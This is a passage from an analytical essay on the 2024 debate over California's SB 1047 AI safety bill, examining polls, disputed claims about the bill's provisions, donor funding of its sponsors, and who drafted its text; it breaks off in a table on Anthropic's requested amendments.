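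Opponents circulated a poll with the reverse result. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against, without saying who had paid for it. Rosenblatt's firm, Bold Decision, first told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. It then described a law under which small startups might pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not implementing "orders from state bureaucrats". The question included a warning that companies might leave the state, but no argument for the bill.

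A 2024 American Prospect article called this a push poll in its headline, *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill*. Strictly, a push poll is campaigning disguised as a survey, whereas Bold Decision interviewed an ordinary sample of 1,005 likely voters. But its question was loaded and misleading about the bill, since a startup could have faced such a fine only after spending a very large sum on computing power.

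Ball and AIPI then agreed on the wording of a poll question. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the full text. The question described the bill's main duties, opponents' fear that the bill would centralise the industry and harm open-source AI, and supporters' fear of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Among 1,018 likely voters, 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. Among Republicans, 53 percent supported it.

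| California poll, 2024 | Who ran or paid for it | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, 18–22 May | Client not named | For only | 77% | Not reported |
| AIPI, July | AIPI | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Bold Decision, 9–12 August | Client not named | Against only | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Ball, 13–14 September | AIPI and Ball | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

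The joint poll deserves the most weight, and some of its other results were less favorable to the backers. When respondents heard fuller arguments, 54 percent sided with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents. When they heard who was on each side, with Hinton, Bengio and Musk among the supporters, the split narrowed to 48 percent versus 33 percent. These questions asked which side people agreed with, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign that the famous names won anyone over.

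The polls also differed on whether California should act. Bold Decision's respondents preferred federal to state policy by 51 to 25, while respondents in the joint poll favored, by 47 to 34, having California take the lead if Congress did not act. That condition probably explains much of the difference.

Most respondents were reacting to a paragraph they had just read and cannot have had firm views about audits or "reasonable care". Even so, a majority supported the bill after reading the case against it, in wording that one of its best-informed critics had approved. This makes it unlikely that only a fringe wanted such a law.

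### Jail

Wiener's July letter dealt mostly with the text of the bill, which changed several times during the debate. He attacked hardest Y Combinator's claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), in Politico's newsletter, explained that the claim was based on a requirement that developers certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with the safety standards.

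Y Combinator's claim was false. The June text did contain that penalty, but perjury means knowingly lying, and a developer who fails to foresee a misuse has not lied. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, checked the claim against California's legal standard and sided with Wiener. The bill before the Assembly committee in June also excused a developer who wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith, provided it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it complied.

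a16z made a better argument in its August reply. The firm accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury requiring purposeful conduct, but pointed out that executives would have to swear to matters including how large a harm a model might cause and how likely the company's safeguards were to fail. Nobody can state such things precisely. The firm said lawyers would tell their clients to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates less informative.

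Brookings also mentioned a fear that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the provision. The August amendments replaced perjury with California's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. Brookings doubted this would make much practical difference, because prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and seldom win convictions.

### The "kill switch"

Critics said that a kill-switch requirement would prevent developers from releasing open models, since nobody can shut down copies that strangers have downloaded. Wiener replied that the bill had never required developers to control copies no longer in their possession, and that recent amendments had made this "crystal clear". *Lies and deception*, a piece Lovely wrote jointly with Transformer, listed the kill-switch claim as one of a16z's two main falsehoods.

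The bill's text offers Wiener less support on this point. In early June, the bill defined "full shutdown" as stopping a model on machines in the custody or control of its developer or of a computing cluster's operator. A separate clause exempted models released under licences that the owner did not grant case by case, which would cover typical open releases. The California Chamber of Commerce reasonably complained that this exemption was hard to interpret.

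The committee rewrote the definition later that month to reassure open-source developers, but the new wording created another problem. It listed "a covered model" and, separately, "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Read literally, the words about control applied only to the derivatives. Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, which supports Wiener's reading, but a16z could reasonably point out that the first item wasn't limited to models a developer controlled.

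The bill still had this wording when Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that the kill switch would devastate open-source AI, and when Zoe Lofgren raised the same objection in her letter to Wiener, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Brookings called Li's claim ambiguous rather than a clear misrepresentation. In August, legislators added the missing words, limiting the duty to models the developer controlled. Wiener probably described his intent accurately, but his text was not completely clear until then.

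Developers of open models would have faced a liability problem even if the shutdown clause had been perfectly drafted. Brookings noted that people can strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might decide that releasing a dangerous model without restrictions was not reasonable care.

Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the CAIS Action Fund, defended that outcome in *Nathan Calvin on California's AI bill SB 1047* (2024), an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He imagined a future version of Meta's Llama that could easily break into critical infrastructure and whose only guardrail anyone could cheaply remove. Meta should not be able to disclaim all responsibility for what followed, he said, though it would be liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care. He added that the bill did not cover any existing Llama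 model. On his account, the bill was far milder than a ban on open-source AI, but some very capable models might still have to stay closed.

### Proof of safety

The other main falsehood on Lovely's list was a16z's statement that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes. The June version of the bill required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". According to Brookings, researchers at Caltech made a similar mistake when they objected that such proof was virtually impossible.

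The worry had more basis in the spring. The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a marked-up version of the bill from April, required a developer seeking an exemption to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. That is a demanding test for a model that does not exist yet. But a developer who could not meet it could still train the model under the bill's safety duties, so even this version did not require developers to prove safety before doing research.

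In August, a16z again shifted to a stronger argument, that the bill specified what "reasonable assurance" did not mean but never defined it. The final bill required "reasonable care" instead. Brookings thought this was probably a lower standard, but one with centuries of court decisions behind it. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* lists it among the changes in the version that passed. The amendment suggests that the complaint about vagueness had merit, but it does not vindicate the claim about proof.

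### Startups, federal guidance and Wiener's own mistake

Wiener told the investors that the bill did not apply to startups, because it covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. a16z replied that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". This was partly right, because the bill at the time had no dollar threshold for fine-tuning, though it did have a computing threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. The $10 million threshold was added later.

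The firm then wrongly said that at least three existing models, including GPT-4, already exceeded the threshold. It counted the computing power used to train those models from scratch, but the threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered, and no covered model was known to exist. The firm was also wrong that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, since the bill's duties fell on whoever did the original training or a very large amount of fine-tuning.

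Some critics attacked provisions that were no longer in the bill. In August, Lofgren, Khanna and other House Democrats told Newsom that the bill would make companies follow guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency, that did not yet exist. The backers replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill did not require this and that NIST had published guidance in July. They were right about the current text. But until the June amendments, the bill required developers to "implement all covered guidance", including NIST's. The later version required them only to consider it.

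Wiener's July letter to startup investors also contained an error. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. According to the committee's summary, the June text also allowed action over an imminent threat, and it did not clearly make civil penalties depend on harm. The Nation (2024) reported in mid-August that Anthropic wanted Wiener to drop enforcement before harm occurred, and that he was reluctant to give up this power, which his letter had said the bill lacked. Brookings says that the final amendments removed the power to sue over negligent practices alone.

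On balance, the backers were more accurate than the opponents about what the bill said. The claims about jail and proof of safety were wrong when opponents made them, and both reached a wide audience. The kill-switch claim overstated a real flaw and should not be counted as a lie.

### The opponents' own interests

Transformer reported that a16z and Y Combinator, which presented themselves as defenders of small companies against the giants, each owned a stake in OpenAI. Those stakes complicate that claim, although an investor in both OpenAI and many small companies may sincerely worry about the small ones.

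Li's case is more serious, because her Fortune article didn't mention that a16z had invested in her company, which was valued at about $1 billion. House Democrats and Pelosi then cited her as an authority, and OpenAI cited them in its letter against the bill, so the governor received an argument from someone with a financial stake as if it were independent academic opinion. Readers should have been told about the investment. But Li also criticized wording in the shutdown clause that legislators later fixed, and anyone who dismissed the article because of a16z's money would have missed that problem.

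Some of the backers' replies went well beyond disclosure. Lovely concluded that opponents had chosen their personal profits over the truth. The reasoning is the same as in Chau's case against CAIS: the speaker has an interest and the accuser thinks the statement is false, so the speaker must be acting in bad faith. Alexander speculated about Pelosi's share portfolio and her daughter's political future, admitting that he was getting "more conspiratorial", but offered no evidence that either had affected her position.

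Lovely had better evidence than a list of investments. In 2023, a16z had told President Biden that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing why AI models behave as they do, had been "resolved". According to Lovely, Casado later retracted this but kept the claim pinned to his Twitter timeline for months. If a speaker has a record of repeating claims after they have been corrected, that is a good reason to check the next one. Lovely also named Ball and the journalist Timothy Lee as critics who had argued in good faith, so he was not accusing everyone who opposed the bill.

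Calvin offered a more charitable explanation of the opponents' motives. He considered the bill modest and thought many of them opposed it because they feared that other states would copy it or that it would be a first step towards shutting down AI development. Someone with no investments could have that fear, and it would explain why the amendments won over so few people.

Pointing to the opponents' money does answer one claim, that the bill was a scheme to protect the largest AI companies. Transformer found in July that every major developer was lobbying against the bill or belonged to a trade group that was, though members do not always share a group's position.

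The backers' answer does not address the charge about their own donors. If Open Philanthropy's grants bought influence over the bill, a16z's holdings do not change that. After the veto, Newsom made Li one of the leaders of a working group on frontier AI. Despite her ties to a16z, Senator Scott Wiener's office cited the group's work in 2025 as background to SB 53.

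## Whether donors shaped the bill

Most of the Center for AI Safety's known funding came from rich donors: Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune came from Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, who made his from Skype and investing; and, in 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried. Critics wrote mostly about Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, although Tallinn's money was much more closely connected to the lobbying.

### Open Philanthropy and the exit grant

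Open Philanthropy made four grants to CAIS in twelve months, worth $12,485,288 in all.

| Award date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | Exit grant, about one year of operations |

Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety*, its page on the largest grant, lists the amounts. Ball's figure of "nearly $10m" was a little low. It fits the two big grants for general support, which total $9.2 million, and leaves out the February grant. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety*, a page from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, shows that the February grant paid for philosophers and research prizes, so leaving it out of an argument about lobbying was reasonable.

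Open Philanthropy knew that it was paying for some advocacy. In November 2022 it described CAIS's work as technical research and field-building, but when it announced the April 2023 grant, five months before Wiener published his outline, it described the work as "research, field-building, and advocacy". The label "general support" is weak evidence of whether Open Philanthropy hoped to fund lobbying. American tax law penalises private foundations that earmark grants for lobbying, so a foundation would use that label whether or not it hoped some of the money would go on lobbying.

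The October 2023 grant is harder to fit into the critics' account. Open Philanthropy called it an "exit grant", a final grant that gives an organisation time to find other funders. It came a month after Wiener's outline and four months before the full bill, which would have been an odd time to leave for a donor trying to pass a law through CAIS. Open Philanthropy also gave up a funder's main leverage over a charity, the power not to renew.

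But Open Philanthropy's money did help CAIS during the campaign. A year from October 2023 ends within weeks of Newsom's veto, so the exit grant helped to keep CAIS running for the whole life of the bill, and CAIS may also have had money left from the larger grants. Open Philanthropy published no reason for its decision to stop funding CAIS, so the decision is weak evidence of what it thought of SB 1047. The charge that it directed CAIS's policy work would fail if it left because it disliked that work, but would be about as strong as before if it simply thought CAIS could by then raise money elsewhere.

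One online grant aggregator's entry for a further $8.5 million from Open Philanthropy to CAIS in 2024 is probably a mistake. If it were correct, the donor would have resumed funding CAIS during the fight over the bill. But Open Philanthropy's own page still showed only the four grants in 2025, and the tax filings collected in Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* include nothing from Good Ventures for 2024. Open Philanthropy's list is better evidence than Grantable's data, which have gaps (the exit grant is missing too).

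Grantable records $333,333 from OpenAI's nonprofit in 2024 for AI safety research. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 that year. The sum is small compared with Open Philanthropy's, but it shows that a list of gifts is not a reliable guide to a donor's position on a bill.

### How CAIS became "SBF-funded"

In June 2024, Chau called CAIS "SBF-funded", referring to payments made two years earlier. FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, paid CAIS at least $6.5 million between May and September 2022. The figure became public through a court filing, which Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported.

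That was an enormous gift for a charity that had started only in April. CAIS's income for 2022 was $6.66 million, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, a summary of its tax return. That is too little to include both FTX's money and Open Philanthropy's November grant. Since Grantable dates the Good Ventures payments to 2023, FTX probably supplied nearly all of CAIS's income in its first year. CAIS spent only about $817,000 of that income by the end of the year.

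FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The managers of a bankrupt company can sometimes recover gifts it made before the collapse, because the money should have gone to its creditors. On 25 October 2023, FTX asked a Delaware court for a subpoena requiring CAIS to hand over information about the payments and any contracts behind them. The request was part of a wider search for money that had left the company, and was not an accusation against CAIS. It came in the same month as the exit grant, but Open Philanthropy's account of the grant does not mention FTX.

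The threat to CAIS seems to have faded. FTX's cryptocurrency and its stake in Anthropic rose in value, which made it less urgent to recover old payments, as the American Bankruptcy Institute explained. In October 2024, FTX won court approval to repay its customers in full, Fortune (2024) reported. The deadline for suing recipients who had not agreed to extend it passed that November, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post does not discuss CAIS, and it is unclear whether CAIS repaid anything, extended its deadline or just waited. Some recipients did repay money, including Effective Ventures, a British charity at the centre of effective altruism, which returned $4.2 million, according to a regulator's statement quoted in *habryka's Quick takes*.

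Andreessen's 2023 essay had put Bankman-Fried's donations in the past. The adjective Chau used a year later gave no date, so readers could easily have thought Bankman-Fried's money was behind the bill. By then Bankman-Fried was in prison and his foundation had been gone for a year and a half, so he was in no position to direct anyone's policy. Critics can fairly say that money from a fraud helped CAIS get started. But the gift came before the fraud was exposed, and it has no bearing on whether the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations is sensible.

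### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which runs grant rounds for organisations concerned with humanity's long-term survival. He supported CAIS and its lobbying arm, the Action Fund, before and during the campaign for SB 1047.

| Tallinn's money | To the Action Fund | To CAIS |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 grant round | $600,000 | $909,154 |
| 2024, Initiative Committee | $1,000,000 | $1,300,000 |
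| 2024 grant round | $1,621,000 | $1,146,000 |

If no gift appears in two of these lists, he gave or pledged about $3.2 million to the Action Fund over the two years. Some of that money could not have helped SB 1047. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) covers a round in the second half of 2024, and $501,000 of the Action Fund's share had not yet been paid when SFF announced the results.

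The 2023 money matters more, because the Action Fund was then new and small. Assessors recommended $420,000 for it, but it had already received a $600,000 "speculation grant", an early award that SFF makes before a round is finished. SFF let the larger amount stand (Survival and Flourishing Fund 2023). The Action Fund's total income that year was $718,870, all from contributions, according to Intellispect, which reproduces its Form 990, the tax return that American nonprofits file. A 501(c)(4) does not have to name its donors publicly, so the return does not show who gave what. But if the $600,000 arrived within the year, as its timing suggests, Tallinn supplied about 83 percent of the group's income.

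Critics could not have seen this return during the fight over the bill. According to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, it reached the tax authorities on 15 November 2024, nearly seven weeks after the veto. It reports two employees, $139,139 in costs and no payments to outside lobbyists. The group finished 2023 with $606,431 in cash, so most of Tallinn's money would still have been in the bank when Wiener introduced SB 1047.

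The return also shows no contributions from related organisations. CAIS therefore does not seem to have passed Open Philanthropy's grants on to its lobbying arm in 2023, although it may have helped in other ways. Hendrycks worked five unpaid hours a week as the Action Fund's president while running CAIS, which had paid him $119,465 in 2022. To that extent, donors to CAIS were probably subsidising the lobbying.

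Tallinn also sat on the board of CAIS. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn* (2023), a biography for a Singapore conference on AI, lists him as a member of the charity's board in December 2023, two months before the bill appeared. Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn* also lists him on the CAIS board. Board members can question a budget and help to remove a director, so he had power over CAIS whether or not he used it. He was not an officer or trustee of the Action Fund in 2023. Still, a large donor's seat on the CAIS board is better evidence for the critics than anything in Open Philanthropy's list of grants.

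How much Tallinn personally decides depends on whether the money goes through a grant round or the Initiative Committee. In a grant round, assessors estimate how useful each extra dollar would be to each applicant, and an algorithm turns their estimates into recommended amounts. Tallinn chooses how far to defer to each assessor and can adjust the results. The assessors may also back work outside his stated priorities, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn is more active in the Initiative Committee, where he, two advisers and a few anonymous voters approach organisations that have not applied and sometimes propose the projects themselves, according to the fund's *Initiative Committee*.

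The committee takes ideas to its grantees, which is close to what critics meant when they said donors directed the policy. But its $1 million to the Action Fund was for general support. When it wanted particular work from CAIS, it specified the work, as it did with $300,000 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the federal agency in charge of export controls. SB 1047 is not mentioned in any of the listed grants.

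Tallinn's money also reached people and groups that seemed to support the bill independently. In 2024 the committee gave $300,000 to the AI Policy Institute, whose polls the backers quoted, and $4 million to Mila, the research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. It gave $200,000 to 80,000 Hours, whose podcast interviewed Nathan Calvin about the bill. Scott Alexander, who later published the backers' story on his blog, was one of six assessors on the track that recommended $1.5 million for the Action Fund in the second half of the year.

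The sponsor, the pollster and Bengio had a donor in common, and a legislator who counted them as three separate voices would have wanted to know that. The shared donor does not make the polls wrong, and Ball himself had agreed on the wording of the most important one. Bengio had publicly warned about extinction in 2023, well before the Mila grant.

### The other two sponsors

Encode Justice, like CAIS, had backing from billionaires. It had early support from Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, who has no particular connection with effective altruism. By 2026 the group, now called Encode, was thanking two funders with ties to Tallinn, SFF and the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded. It also thanked the Archewell Foundation, the Heising-Simons Foundation and others. It refuses money from corporations and from executives at the top AI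 companies.

In 2024, SFF recommended $50,000 for Encode, about 3 percent of what it recommended for the Action Fund in the same round, and the main panel of assessors contributed none of it. A sum that small is unlikely to have bought Encode's support for SB 1047, which Encode was already sponsoring.

Chris Hughes, another of Facebook's founders, helped start Economic Security California Action's network in 2016. The group does not appear in any of SFF's lists for 2023 and 2024. All three sponsors had rich backers, but the backers were different people with different aims.

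### The housing route

Donors might also have influenced Wiener through gifts to housing groups. Ball estimated that Open Philanthropy had given YIMBY groups around $5 million, including $500,000 to California YIMBY before it sponsored SB 10, a Wiener bill that became law in 2021.

The $500,000 figure is probably too low, so Ball could have made this part of his case stronger. Open Philanthropy also gave California YIMBY $2 million over two years, after two grants in 2018, and added $350,000 to complete a matching offer. The date of the $2 million grant is uncertain, but it very likely came before SB 10, because none of the research cited for it is later than 2018.

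Open Philanthropy said openly that the $2 million grant was meant to change Californian law. It argued that campaigners in a state capital can win large victories without enormous resources, and that each new home in coastal California was worth the low hundreds of thousands of dollars to society. The money came from a 501(c)(4), so it could pay for lobbying, and it went to a group that lobbied in Sacramento. Open Philanthropy's grants to CAIS, by contrast, went to the charity rather than the Action Fund, and the published descriptions mention neither California nor any bill.

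California YIMBY had several other donors. 48 Hills, a San Francisco news site hostile to the group, reported $1 million from the payments company Stripe and $500,000 raised by the technology executives Nat Friedman and Zack Rosen. It put the group's revenue for the 2019 fiscal year at $6.3 million. Open Philanthropy was an important donor, but California YIMBY would have survived without it.

Long before SB 1047, housing activists had accused Wiener of serving a different set of donors. In *Inside Game*, a report for the campaign group Housing Is A Human Right, McDonald described Wiener, California YIMBY and Big Tech as partners in a "pro-gentrification" agenda. The idea that technology money had bought Wiener's loyalty is hard to square with his carrying a bill in 2024 that Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed. Critics can't easily hold both theories, and since each fits some of Wiener's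 donors, such a fit is weak evidence for either.

The order of events also counts against the housing theory. Wiener's first major housing law, SB 35, passed in 2017, before Open Philanthropy's first grant to California YIMBY in April 2018. Wiener also takes on difficult subjects unrelated to effective altruism. Mother Jones' *Scott Wiener Defeated California's NIMBYs. Can He Fix America's Housing Crisis?* (2025) lists his bills from a single year, which covered public transit, masks on federal agents, the price of insulin and the privacy of people who change gender, as well as AI. The housing grants may have made him more willing to take a call from someone in effective altruism. Alexander's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* gives a more ordinary explanation, that somebody asked his former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator, who took it seriously.

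### Agreement or direction

The payments alone don't show whether donors were choosing allies or giving orders, so other evidence is needed. Moskovitz and Tallinn both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) nine months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so they clearly shared CAIS's concern about extinction. CAIS wrote the statement and its donors signed it, which suggests that the donors were not dictating CAIS's views. But Open Philanthropy had already given CAIS three grants by then, so the signatures don't show who had persuaded whom.

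A change of position after a grant would be better evidence. If CAIS had opposed liability for developers, for example, and then supported it soon after receiving money from a donor who favoured it, the grant might explain the change. This test is hard to apply to CAIS, which took FTX's money within about a month of opening and never went long without large donors. Hendrycks's earlier writing is a better place to look for views he held before anyone funded them.

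Letters, contracts and marked-up drafts would be better evidence. A message from Tallinn or an Open Philanthropy officer asking for a particular threshold would strongly support the charge. Ball and Chau produced no such documents. FTX's subpoena might have uncovered contracts, but they would have been from 2022, before the bill existed.

All three of CAIS's big donors had money in Anthropic. Tallinn led its first funding round in 2021, Moskovitz joined that round, and FTX invested the following year. A critic could reasonably suspect a selfish motive, since costly rules might hurt Anthropic's smaller rivals more than Anthropic. But Anthropic refused to support SB 1047 until Wiener changed it, and donors steering the bill for Anthropic's benefit would not have begun with a text that Anthropic wanted to weaken.

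The money still made a difference. When Wiener's office began asking people about AI in 2023, CAIS had staff who could answer because Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and Tuna had paid for them. Without Tallinn, the Action Fund might have started with little more than $100,000. Ball complained that only effective altruists turned up in Sacramento, and large grants are a good part of the reason they could. That is serious influence, though a16z, with its $35 billion, could have matched it at any time.

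The list of sponsors for SB 53, Wiener's next attempt, in the year after the veto, is further evidence. It included Encode but not the Action Fund, although Encode had received far less from Tallinn, and his support for the Action Fund had grown from 2023 to 2024.

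## Who wrote the bill, and the decision to set up a lobbying arm

A month before Ball wrote that CAIS had drafted SB 1047 "in all but name", Brandon Gorrell used the same phrase in Pirate Wires. In Gorrell's account, Wiener contacted CAIS about regulating AI, CAIS set up a lobbying arm, and Wiener asked that arm to co-sponsor a bill, which it then wrote. Gorrell wrote mainly about Dan Hendrycks's stake in an AI safety company, which matters much less if CAIS did not control the text. His direct evidence that it did was weak. He noted that Hendrycks had posted a detailed defence of the provisions soon after Wiener introduced the bill and had testified for it on 2 July, but the head of any sponsoring group would know the bill that well.

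### From the salons to a bill of intent

Astral Codex Ten quotes a New York Times report that Wiener got the idea for the bill at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, a series of evenings in 2023 where young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers discussed the future of AI. Nathan Calvin of the CAIS Action Fund told 80,000 Hours much the same, saying that people at such gatherings talk about AI risk a great deal and that Wiener became interested on his own. Many of the guests were probably close to the AI safety world, so Wiener was hearing its arguments before he had any sponsors, but neither account describes CAIS recruiting him.

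Wiener announced SB 294, his bill of intent, on 13 September 2023. It was less than three pages long, TIME reported, and it set no figure for the computing power that would bring a model under the law. Wiener said he had not decided whether companies or individual employees should be liable, or which agency would enforce the rules. Such outlines are common in Sacramento. Micheli's *Some statistics from the 2023-24 legislative session* counts 744 bills of intent among the 4,821 that legislators introduced. SB 294 reached the Senate Rules Committee before Wiener withdrew it, according to Government Technology.

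The outline already contained much of SB 1047. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, the announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, proposed safety tests for the most advanced models, disclosure of companies' safety plans, liability for foreseeable harm, checks on the customers of cloud computing companies, and the public computing cluster CalCompute. His office credited one outside group with advice on the outline, the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation founded by Paul Christiano. The announcement does not mention CAIS or any sponsor. Critics were right that Wiener took early advice from AI safety researchers, but the ones he publicly thanked did not work at CAIS.

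### The lobbying arm

Calvin gave his fullest account of the Action Fund's origins in May 2024, when he and Ball were guests on *Examining SB 1047, California's Proposed AI Legislation*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Gorrell's article came out two months later, so Calvin was not yet answering the charge. He said CAIS created the fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking it for help, and a charity could not do that kind of direct policy work. He slightly overstated the restriction, since charities may lobby within limits, but a group that expected to sponsor legislation had good reason not to risk exceeding them.

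Gorrell's first version of the sequence left out a step, and Pirate Wires corrected it after hearing from Calvin, but the two accounts still differ slightly. Calvin told the site that CAIS created the fund after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor". The corrected article says a more general contact came first, then the fund's creation, then the invitation to sponsor. The article's order fits the dates better. The Action Fund's registration to lobby in Washington took effect on 11 September 2023, two days before Wiener announced SB 294, and Calvin said on the podcast that Wiener had approached the sponsors once the outline was out. The accounts could both be true if Wiener raised the idea of sponsorship privately that summer.

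The order matters because a group that sets up a lobbying arm and then looks for a legislator is promoting its own bill. In every version, including Gorrell's, Wiener made the first approach. The Washington registration also suggests that CAIS had more in mind than one bill in California.

A separate lobbying arm has some advantages for the public, since it keeps its own accounts and, in this case, sponsored the bill openly. But Hendrycks ran both the research organisation and the lobbying arm, so legislators could easily have given his lobbying the trust due to him as a researcher.

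### How California bills get written

Outsiders write a large share of California's laws. The Los Angeles Times article *California lawmakers and lobbyists hustle to write hundreds of bills* (2019) explains that a lobbyist may draft an entire bill, which a legislator then introduces as his or her own.

*Groups as Lawmakers* (Kroeger 2022), a study of the California legislature's bill analyses from 1993 to 2014, found that 40 percent of the bills introduced, and over 60 percent of those that became law, listed an outside sponsor. Columbia Journalism Review reported that an earlier San Jose *Mercury News* count for the 2007–08 session found similar shares, 39 percent of all bills and 60 percent of those that passed.

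Later figures are lower, perhaps only because legislators had become more discreet. KQED's *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself* found a named sponsor for only 15 percent of the bills in the 2013–14 session. Legislative staff told KQED that members had stopped naming sponsors after the *Mercury News* embarrassed them in 2010. No rule requires anyone to name a bill's sponsor or reveal who wrote its text.

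Sponsors do very different amounts of work. A former lobbyist told KQED that the job can include drafting the bill, writing the talking points and lobbying for votes, while a union official described it mainly as working with the author and running a public campaign. Assemblyman Ken Cooley openly said he had not written his own bill, which would have loosened parts of the state's climate law, and called the subject "pretty darn arcane". A manufacturers' association had asked "technical and legal experts" to draft the language, and the bill would have directly helped that association's industry.

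By these standards, it would have been ordinary for a sponsor to draft technical provisions for SB 1047. In one respect, the bill owed less to outsiders than most. Kroeger describes sponsors as groups that write a bill and then find a legislator to carry it, whereas Wiener published his outline first and then looked for groups to help him fill it in. Kroeger also found that legislators rely less on sponsored bills as they gain experience, and Wiener had been passing major laws since 2017.

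The practice is common but not necessarily good, and Columbia Journalism Review described it as a scandal. A critic who objects to lobbyists drafting laws can object to SB 1047 on that ground, but would also have to object to more than half of the laws California passed in the years Kroeger studied.

### What the sponsors added

On the podcast, Calvin said the sponsors had provided "technical advising" and that Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions. In August he told 80,000 Hours that the sponsors had put "additional technical meat on the bones" of the outline. He said Wiener was "very deeply in the details", whereas some legislators leave such things to their staff. Calvin had reasons to play down his own side's role. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who was on the same side, gave the sponsors more credit, attributing to them much of the bill's "specifics and support",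 though he only guessed at what CAIS itself had contributed.

Comparing the outline with the first full text a committee heard shows roughly what changed after the sponsors joined. The right-hand column is based on the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

| Provision | SB 294 as announced, September 2023 | SB 1047, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | Yes, with no figure | 10^26 operations, or similar performance |
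| Safety tests and plans | Yes | Yes, in much more detail |
| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | Yes |
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes |
| Oversight body | An unnamed "reviewing body" | Frontier Model Division |
| Ability to shut models down | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Certificates under penalty of perjury | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Uniform public prices for AI models and computing power | Not mentioned | Yes |

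This comparison helps the critics, because if CAIS wrote the parts that were added or expanded after the outline, it wrote much of what people were angry about. Jeffries attacked the shutdown requirement, Y Combinator attacked the perjury clause, and many opponents attacked the Frontier Model Division. The shutdown requirement and the perjury clause appeared only after the outline, and the division was far more powerful than the body Wiener had sketched. It would have reviewed companies' annual certificates, written safety standards, accredited private inspectors and proposed jury instructions.

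But the table cannot show who wrote the provisions. Three sponsors joined the bill, and Wiener's office was also asking researchers and companies for comments that autumn. The pricing rule fits Economic Security California Action, which was concerned about corporate power, much better than it fits CAIS.

CalCompute is the one provision with a named source, but accounts of its origin differ. Alexander credits Economic Security with the idea. In a February release, Economic Security California Action (2024) promoted the bill largely through CalCompute, as a way to give people with good ideas the computing power they could not afford. But CalCompute was already in SB 294, which, according to Calvin, came before Wiener approached the sponsors. Wiener's office said at the time that CalCompute built on a proposal from Stanford. Either Economic Security was talking to Wiener earlier than Calvin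 suggested, or Alexander's anonymous sources had simplified the story.

Whoever thought of CalCompute, it had nothing to do with extinction. It is also in SB 53, where a group called Secure AI Project replaced the CAIS Action Fund among the sponsors, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)*. Wiener could evidently write a narrower law on the safety of advanced AI without the Action Fund as a sponsor.

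### The August amendments

CAIS seems not to have controlled the bill's text, since Wiener's office was inviting changes from other people. Before the May podcast, the office told the host, Nathan Labenz, that there would be many chances to amend the bill over the coming months, and Labenz planned to take his guests' suggestions to Wiener in person. The largest changes came in August, after a letter from an AI company.

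On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill as it stood but would if legislators made a long list of amendments. It objected most to letting the state sue companies over their safety practices before anyone had been harmed. It argued that nobody yet knew what the best practices were, so a new agency might well enforce the wrong ones. It wanted companies to write and publish their own safety plans, and to share liability if a weak plan contributed to a catastrophe.

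Wicks's committee passed an amended bill on 15 August, and much of Anthropic's list was in it.

| Anthropic's request | Result |
|---|---|
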